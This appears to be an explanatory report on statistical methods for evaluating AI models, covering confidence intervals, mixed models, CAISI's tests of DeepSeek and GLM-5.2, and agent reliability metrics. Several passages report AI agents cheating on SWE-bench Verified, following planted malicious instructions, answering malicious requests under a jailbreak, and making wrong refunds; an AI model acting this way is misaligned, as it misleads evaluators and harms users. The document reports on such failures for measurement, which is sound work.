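| Paired, averaged over many trials | 2 to 4 points |

Wang's result differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition helps little because they measured different things. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from how hard the chosen items are. Comparing two models on the same items removes much of that uncertainty, and what remains is largely chance, which repetition can average out. So the rail agency should spend its budget on more requests if it wants to know how well one assistant works, but extra trials of each request may be worthwhile if it is choosing between two similar assistants.

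Comparing more models also increases the chance of finding a false difference. A study of 22 models contains 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would still appear to differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that compares every pair, including those a user might prefer not to report, and corrects for the number of comparisons.

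### How large a test needs to be

Evaluators can calculate before a test whether it is large enough to answer their question. This is called power analysis. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With a paired comparison, Miller's formula for the smallest difference that meets both conditions is

difference = 2.8 × √((*D* + *W*ₐ/*K*ₐ + *W*ᵦ/*K*ᵦ)/*n*).

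*D* is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' probabilities of success. It is small when the same items are hard for both models. *W* and *K* are defined as before, with one value for each model. The 2.8 follows from the two conditions.

In Miller's example, items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other (a correlation of 0.5), and the models' probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 198 items, increasing the number of trials per item from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference between their scores from about 13 points to about 7.5. The reduction would be smaller on a benchmark like Zhou and colleagues', where models' answers rarely change from right to wrong.

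The rail agency can use assistants A and B to roughly estimate the quantity under the square root, which is about 0.098 before dividing by *n*. With 198 requests, the agency could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. It would need about 310 requests to detect a difference of 5 points and about 1,900 to detect 2. If the assistants differ by only two points, their prices probably matter more than the benchmark, and the agency could stop testing.

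### What the interval leaves out

All these calculations hold the prompt, the scaffold and the scoring method fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (Messing, 2026) shows that leaving out their effects matters more as a test gets larger. Suppose rewording the instructions typically moves a score by 3 points. On 198 items the reported standard error is 2.8 points, but including the effect of rewording raises it to √(2.8² + 3²) = 4.1. On 10,000 items the reported error, which applies only to the prompt used, falls to 0.4, but the error including rewording is still 3.0.

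Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had LLM judges score the same contests and calculated the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 contests, the intervals contained the average result across all judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 contests, only 78% did.

How much each omitted setting matters depends on the test. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of LLM judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and the prompt for less than 1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% and the prompt for less than 3%. A small trial run with several prompts and judges would show an evaluator which of them to vary in the full test. If that costs too much, the evaluator can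 at least follow the draft and name the settings that the interval doesn't cover.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two columns of margins in the earlier table correspond to the two kinds of accuracy defined in the companion document NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, i.e. the average of *p* over the *n* items. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark, i.e. the average of *p* over the whole population from which the *n* items came.

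The same score can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. The estimate of benchmark accuracy varies only because of randomness in the model's answers. The estimate of generalized accuracy also varies with the choice of items, so its interval is wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as some pairs do in NIST's results.

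Researchers disagree about how often benchmark accuracy is the right target. The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 publishes intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Wang considers this incorrect because readers nearly always care about the underlying ability rather than those particular tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures* (Ye, 2026) treats the fixed set of tasks as a legitimate target when the benchmark itself is of interest, for example when an evaluator reports performance on a published test or compares two models on the same problems. This would cover a ranking on Terminal-Bench's own tasks, but not a claim that one model is better at command-line work. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, but after Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the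 intervals for all 16 pairs overlapped.

The rail agency needs generalized accuracy because passengers will send requests that weren't in the test. An engineer checking whether a software update broke any of 200 required functions needs benchmark accuracy, because the check concerns only those functions.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. This kind of statistical model is common in other fields but still unusual in AI evaluation. The standard form for right-or-wrong answers has three parts:

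- *Y*ᵢⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(*p*ᵢⱼ). Language model *j* answers item *i* correctly on trial *k* with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, independently of its other trials.
- log(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ. The left side is the log-odds, which converts a probability into a number that can take any value. On this scale, the language model's ability *a*ⱼ raises the chance of success and the item's difficulty *d*ᵢ lowers it.
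- *d*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²). The difficulties follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a spread of σ.

The model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed quantities to estimate and difficulties as random draws from a population. The third part lets an evaluator generalize, since it describes items that nobody has written yet.

Suppose a language model has an ability of 2 and σ is also 2. On an item of average difficulty, its log-odds of success are 2 − 0 = 2, which is an 88% chance. The chance falls to 50% on an item with a difficulty of 2 and rises to 98% on an item with a difficulty of −2. Generalized accuracy is the average chance over the whole bell curve, about 78%. It is lower than the 88% for an average item because hard items reduce the chance of success much more than easy ones can raise it.

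Software fits the model by finding the values of *a*ⱼ and σ that best explain all the answers. It also estimates each item's difficulty, which an ordinary average doesn't provide. Evaluators can add terms for other features, such as a question's subject or language.

### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in many languages). They compared GLMMs with "regression-free" methods, which average the scores without fitting a statistical model. In the simulation, where the true generalized accuracy is known, GLMMs estimated it correctly and with less uncertainty than the regression-free methods.

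On the real benchmarks, the methods gave similar scores for each language model but different intervals. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the results for GPQA-Diamond follow this pattern:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the usual standard error | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
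| Regression-free, with several trials per item | Valid and much narrower | Valid and somewhat narrower |
| GLMM | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The usual formula is therefore safe for generalized accuracy, but an evaluator who uses it for benchmark accuracy will miss real differences between models.

The GLMM also estimated that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how the models did. Questions labeled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students and suitable for experts all had about the same median estimated difficulty. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, an evaluator shouldn't use those labels to claim that a model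 has reached "expert level".

GLMMs can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated trials of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across trials of the same table question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Extra trials would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task. The 83% average also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time, which is important in its own right.

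### How far to trust the model

The narrower intervals are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The standard GLMM assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, which may not be true of real benchmarks. Most of Zhou and colleagues' programming problems were either reliably solved or reliably failed. The standard GLMM also gives each item a single difficulty for all language models. Wang cites two studies in which item response theory, a closely related method from educational testing, worked poorly on language models. One of them found questions on which better language models did worse, which a single difficulty can't explain.

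NIST responds that GLMMs make these assumptions explicit and provide some ways to check them. For instance, a question with an implausible difficulty may have a wrong answer key. NIST also limits its claim to GLMMs that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data. All three methods give similar scores, which is reassuring about the scores but doesn't show that the narrower intervals are correct. Nobody knows the true generalized accuracy on a real benchmark, and a simulation tests only the kinds of data that researchers choose to simulate. An evaluator could get some evidence by fitting the GLMM to half the items and checking how well it predicts scores on the other half.

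Ye's method makes no assumption about how item difficulties are distributed, and its intervals are valid for any number of items and trials. But these intervals are for benchmark accuracy. When Ye extended them to the wider population, they were about twice as wide as those from a leading alternative.

A more serious problem is that benchmark items are rarely a random sample. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems on a programming website, and describe treating these as a sample from a wider population as "an idealisation". If the rail agency used the sample questions from its help page, a GLMM would give a precise estimate only of how its assistants handle easy questions like those. The simple formula has the same weakness, and no calculation from the scores alone can fix it. NIST doesn't claim that one can, and wants evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what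 they assume, so that a reader can judge whether the items resemble the intended use. An evaluator who can't defend a claim about a wider set of questions can report benchmark accuracy instead.

GLMMs are also harder to use than a spreadsheet formula. Free software does the fitting, but the evaluator has to decide which parts of the test to treat as random, and this changes what the result means. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), which compares Gemini models, treats its 428 test items as random, so its results can extend to similar items. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, treats the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so its results can extend to new papers but not to new questions. Someone without statistical training could easily miss this difference.

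NIST doesn't require evaluators to use a GLMM, and says no single formula suits every evaluation. For a single score on a few hundred independent items, the simple formula is usually good enough. If the rail agency has several trials per request, it can average the trials for each request and calculate the standard error from those averages. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy without a GLMM, as long as the requests are a fair sample. A GLMM is more useful to an organization that tests many models on the same items and wants to find faulty items, or to decide whether to spend its next budget on more trials or more questions.

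## CAISI's own model tests, held against the draft

Once the rail agency has its scores and intervals, it must decide what to publish and what to conclude. Practice 3.2 covers sharing an evaluation's details and data, and Practice 3.3 covers limiting claims to what the test supports. CAISI published one evaluation of Chinese models four months before the draft and others after it, so readers can check how far the center follows its own advice.

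### Publishing details and limiting claims

Practice 3.2 starts with the protocol, because a score is hard to interpret without the settings used to produce it. CAISI also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", in a passage that Princeton University quotes. With item-level results, a buyer can run a paired comparison of two assistants, or remove a faulty item and recalculate the score.

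Transcripts contain still more information, and CAISI classes releasing them as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. The model quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. Every agent's most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The accuracy scores don't show this, and the rail agency would want to know it before letting an assistant pay refunds. The researchers therefore want the final version to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety, as well as an aid to reproducing the result.

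Practice 3.3 is about the wording of conclusions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes the common mistake of treating success on International Mathematical Olympiad questions as evidence of a much broader capability that also requires common sense and adaptability. It recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

One of CAISI's headings from September 2025, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models," fails this check because it is broader than what CAISI found. A corrected version would be "In September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks." The corrected version is still true, but the heading was out of date seven months later, when CAISI found a newer DeepSeek model cheaper than a comparable American one on most benchmarks.

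### The evaluations of DeepSeek and Z.ai

The September 2025 evaluation covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

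The security differences were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

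CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, three months after the draft. It compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, and used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI got this figure by combining the results using item response theory, which rates each model's ability much as the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3 does. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of 28. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

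The lag depends on the mix of tests, and CAISI gave the five areas equal weight. V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but 33 to 39 points behind on abstract reasoning, on hacking challenges and on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. A user would therefore notice the lag much more in a cyber agent than in help with mathematics.

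CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. It limited agents to 1 million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and to 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct input token counts as 23% of a token, and all input, including text the model rereads at every step, counts another 2%. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, and its total input with rereading is 20 million. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000. A limit of 1 million weighted tokens can therefore allow over 20 million actual tokens, but readers can't compare it exactly with the 50 million tokens that UK AISI allowed in its cyber tests.

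CAISI's fullest report of 2026 concerns GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the overall finding is that the model probably outperformed every other open-weight model available at the time. CAISI put its general abilities level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6, then four months old. These are some of the scores, in percent, with standard errors:

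| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | No score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32, partly estimated | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
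| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also in the comparison, had the highest ExploitBench score at 57.2%.

GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, although CAISI used the best of 31 attacks against each model. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an agent develops a working attack without being told of any malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

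Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed the public release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. NIST lists GLM-5.3 in its CAISI news, after GLM-5.2. If Z.ai changed the safeguards during those two weeks, a test of the August service and a test of the downloaded weights would measure different systems, so it is especially important for this model to record which one was tested.

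### What the reports disclose

The table compares the three evaluations whose results appear above. For September 2025, it combines CAISI's press release with what later sources report about the full document. For example, in a later test of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST refers readers to the methodology section of the DeepSeek report.

| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
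|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Methodology and benchmark descriptions in the full report | Hardware, scaffold, token budgets, reasoning levels | Hardware, scaffold, token budgets, model precision, safeguards, mathematics prompt |
| Uncertainty | None in the release | 95% interval for the overall score only | Standard error for almost every score |
| Item-level data | None in the release | None | None |
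| Transcripts | None in the release | None | None |
| Limits on claims | Few in the release; the full report has cautions about developers' scores | Explains why DeepSeek's own results look better; marks an estimated score | "Probably" in the main claims; prints Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's comments; lists cases where results may differ |

Disclosure improved between May and July 2026, but it's hard to attribute this to the draft. The May report came out after the draft and has no error figures for individual benchmarks, while the 2025 report already had a methodology section. The difference may just be due to format, since CAISI published the May results for V4 as a short web page and the July results for GLM-5.2 as a 21-page document.

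For a score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, CAISI reports a standard error of 2.0 points, which is what the simple formula gives. CAISI's figure therefore reflects the choice of questions as well as chance in the answers, although CAISI does not explain this. The formula is known to fail on perfect scores, as it does for GPT-5.5's "100.0 ± 0.0" on OTIS-AIME. That benchmark has only 30 questions, and a Wilson interval that counts each question once would run from about 89% to 100%.

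CAISI also doesn't state how many trials it ran per question, though it must have run several in some cases, because a single pass through 30 questions can't produce a score of 98.6%. Neither 2026 report specifies whether agents had internet access, which CAISI singles out in the draft as an important decision. Neither mentions a search for cheating, even though CAISI had found agents cheating on SWE-bench Verified, among other benchmarks, the year before.

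CAISI also defines its SWE-bench Verified score in two ways. In May it defined every result as the percentage of tasks solved, but in July it defined this one as the percentage of test cases passed. GPT-5.5 scored 81% both times. The standard errors match what we would expect if each of 489 tasks were scored as solved or failed, so the May definition is probably right. Item-level data would show which definition CAISI used.

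The same data would help check CAISI's main claim about GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks they share, but none of the eight differences is clearly larger than chance if the errors are independent. The largest, seven points on the hacking challenges, involves a V4 score that CAISI partly estimated from a subset of the tasks and reported without a margin of error. CAISI bases its claim on its aggregate score, which pools all the benchmarks and is more precise. A task-by-task comparison would be a more direct check, but only CAISI can run one. Without that comparison, the claim is probably true but not certain.

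CAISI is more open about a choice that favored GLM-5.2. It used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and reports that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The results for GPT-5.5 and V4 match those from May, so CAISI probably did not rerun those models with the new prompt. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored below both models on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI chose performance optimization over comparability here.

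### Disputes over the findings

The September 2025 release is the easiest to criticize, mostly because of the conclusions officials drew from it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one company and none from France, Canada or other Chinese companies, so the evaluation can't support a claim about foreign AI in general. The two 2026 reports contain no comparable statement.

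CAISI's mandate is another reason for critics to be cautious. Under its present name, the center is tasked with assessing "adversary" systems, and NIST also wants it to help ensure American dominance of international standards. An evaluator with that mission might, without dishonesty, choose tests on which American models do well. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite before it saw V4's results, which rules out picking tests after the fact but doesn't show that the suite was a fair mix to begin with.

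A more technical objection is that CAISI tested the models under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted products, which may have extra filters, so some of the gap between 94% and 8% could come from those filters. The comparison is fair for a company that plans to host DeepSeek itself, but it is less informative about DeepSeek's own app. CAISI addressed this in its GLM-5.2 report by listing the active safeguards and warning that a hosted version might give different results, especially on security.

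The "12 times" figure in the release is also hard to interpret without the two underlying rates. Hijacking rates of 1% and 12% have the same ratio as 5% and 60%, but a buyer would treat the two cases very differently.

Still, there is good support for the main findings of the first evaluation. A difference of 86 points is far too large for chance to explain in any test of reasonable size. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model, which favored the company in the comparison. CAISI also tested downloaded weights, so other researchers can run the same model, whereas a hosted service may change from week to week. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI attributed gaps between its scores and developers' own to differences in agent setup, token budgets, tools, datasets and chance, rather than simply accusing the developers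 of inflating their results.

CAISI's later findings are some evidence that it does not decide the answer in advance. It reported that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. It also excluded two benchmarks from that comparison and gave the reason for each. GLM-5.2's good hijacking result also favored a Chinese developer.

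The developers dispute the size of the American lead. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 is about level with American models that were two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination may explain the difference, since GLM-5.2 could have trained on tasks from other benchmarks but not on PortBench's, which are private. PortBench may also test a skill on which Chinese developers have spent less effort. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks to decide between the two explanations. The abstract-reasoning result for V4 is easier to trust in this respect because an outside group, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote the hidden tasks.

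Journalists and security companies have also rated GLM-5.2 highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said its abilities as an agent rivaled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the cost. CAISI's results don't support that comparison for cyber work. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as either American model, a gap many times the standard error. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test of the downloaded model, GLM-5.2 solved three tasks that required multi-step attacks and showed strong skills in areas such as reverse engineering. That is consistent with CAISI's view of it as a capable cyber model, but doesn't show that it equals the best American ones.

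### What a government tester may need to withhold

CAISI has good reasons to keep some of its data private. The most common is to prevent contamination, which is also why NIST hides the test data in its AITE program. If CAISI published PortBench's tasks, later models could be trained on them and the benchmark would lose most of its value. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping questions or answers private.

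Safety is a stronger reason in a few cases. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, so a transcript of a successful attempt could contain a working attack on out-of-date browsers. Transcripts from the biology test might include detailed answers to sensitive questions, and publishing the most effective jailbreaks would help people use them. CAISI also tested versions of the American models that the public can't get, with some safeguards turned off. The developers may have given access on condition that the outputs stay confidential.

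None of these reasons applies to every result. GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics benchmarks are already public, and a list of which questions each model answered correctly would not help anyone build a weapon. Even for PortBench, CAISI could number the tasks and publish each model's score on each one without describing them. Readers could then run a paired comparison and look for tasks on which strong models do unusually badly. CAISI could let a few outside researchers read the dangerous transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, or publish only the number of runs it reviewed and the faults it found.

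### How other evaluators report results

CAISI's omissions look minor compared with ordinary practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records into a database of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its list of what a report should contain is based on 52 earlier papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Software then checked each record for the listed details.

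The details most often missing are the settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature, maximum reply length, prompt template and reasoning setting. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outsiders had both reported comparable results, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these details and the developers' records contained none.

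The database also had little documentation of the benchmarks themselves, with only 10.7% of what Reuel and colleagues looked for in the median case. Test names can mislead readers too. In one of their examples, GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark within the MATH family, so it can't be compared directly with another model's score on the full set.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so few results have an independent check. Where several organizations had scored the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases aren't a random sample, because organizations mostly repeat tests on well-known models and benchmarks, but the figure is a good reason not to rely on a single unexplained score.

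The percentages probably overstate how much evaluators leave unpublished. A setting can be missing from the database because nobody reported it, or because it was in a PDF that the software didn't process. For the 96.5% figure, a record also counts as incomplete even if only one detail is missing. Reuel and colleagues don't expect evaluators to fill in every field, and designed their cards to be useful when some are blank.

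CAISI's GLM-5.2 report would do better than most on this kind of check but would not pass completely. The report includes the mathematics prompt and the token budgets. For temperature and reply length, it cites Z.ai's recommended settings without giving the values. If Z.ai later edits its recommendations, nobody outside CAISI will be able to tell from the report which values the test used.

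## Measuring whether an agent works every time

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 give each model's average score on each benchmark. The rail agency can't learn from an average whether an assistant that handled a refund correctly today will handle the same refund correctly tomorrow. In its comment of 31 March 2026, Princeton University asks NIST to make this kind of reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Peter Kirgis and Arvind Narayanan signed the comment, which draws on their study of AI agents. The group also presented the study to CAISI in Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response on a different subject.

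Their argument starts from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI 100-1), the agency's general guide to managing AI risks. The framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for all other kinds of trustworthiness. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The researchers want AI 800-2 to give evaluators a way to measure reliability in this sense.

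### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two rail assistants each score 70% on a test of ten tasks. Assistant A always solves the same seven tasks and always fails the other three. Assistant B has a 70% chance of solving any of the ten, each time it tries. One run of the test will probably give them similar scores. Five runs show how different they are:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
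| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of solving a given task at least once in five runs | 100% for seven tasks, 0% for three | 99.8% |
| Chance of solving a given task in all five runs | 100% for seven tasks, 0% for three | 17% |

The last figure for B is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. Researchers call the share of tasks that an agent solves in all *k* runs pass^*k*, while pass@*k* is the share it solves in at least one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by average success and reliability by success in every run.

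If requests resemble the test, a passenger who makes one request has a 70% chance of a correct result from either assistant. But if A's three failures all involve group tickets, the agency can send group tickets to a clerk and let A handle the rest. The agency can't make B safe this way, because B sometimes fails on every kind of request. B is the better choice only where someone can check each result and have B try again.

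### The four dimensions

The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control assess reliability, and found four concerns shared by all these industries. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
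|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Technical faults, changed data and tool formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it is right? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
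| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

**Consistency.** If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a particular task, then

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Assistant A therefore gets a perfect 1. B would score 0.16 if the agency knew its true success rate, but with only five runs per task, B will sometimes get the same result five times by luck, and its score will average about 0.33. Even an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of zero. Scores from five runs are thus somewhat flattering, and evaluators shouldn't compare them with scores from twenty.

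When Princeton sent its comment, the study was still using the first version of its consistency formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results website, that version overestimated how much results varied. Any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final paper. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, the plain-language account by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, come from the old formula.

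To measure **robustness**, the evaluator divides the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 70% to 63% when passengers phrase things differently scores 0.9.

**Predictability.** After each task, the evaluator asks the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those figures match its success rate. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups by confidence and calculates

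calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |*y*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, *y*ᵦ is the group's success rate and *c*ᵦ is its average confidence. Say an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and solves 45 of them (75%), and is 60% confident on 40 tasks and solves 20 (50%). Its score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.87.

Both rail assistants could report 70% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but the agency would not know which refunds to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

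**Safety.** The researchers use a language model to check transcripts for broken rules, then calculate two metrics, compliance and harm severity. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Each of the other tasks gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation, and harm severity is 1 minus the average weight. The overall risk is the share of tasks with violations multiplied by that average weight. Under this formula, 40 minor violations in 1,000 tasks are as bad as ten severe ones, which many organizations would dispute. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

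### What the study found

The version that Princeton submitted to NIST covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15, including several from 2026. The researchers used two benchmarks. One was τ-bench's airline test, limited to the 26 tasks that another team had found free of errors. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files.

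Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. In other runs, they made some of the agent's tools fail or changed the format of dates and field names.

Their main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

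Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their overall success rate. Their discrimination, or ability to tell which of their answers were wrong, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Rewording the task reduced the performance of all 15 agents more than technical faults did. Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* lists one agent with an accuracy of about 30% on GAIA that lost nearly a third of that accuracy when the instructions were reworded, and none when tools failed.

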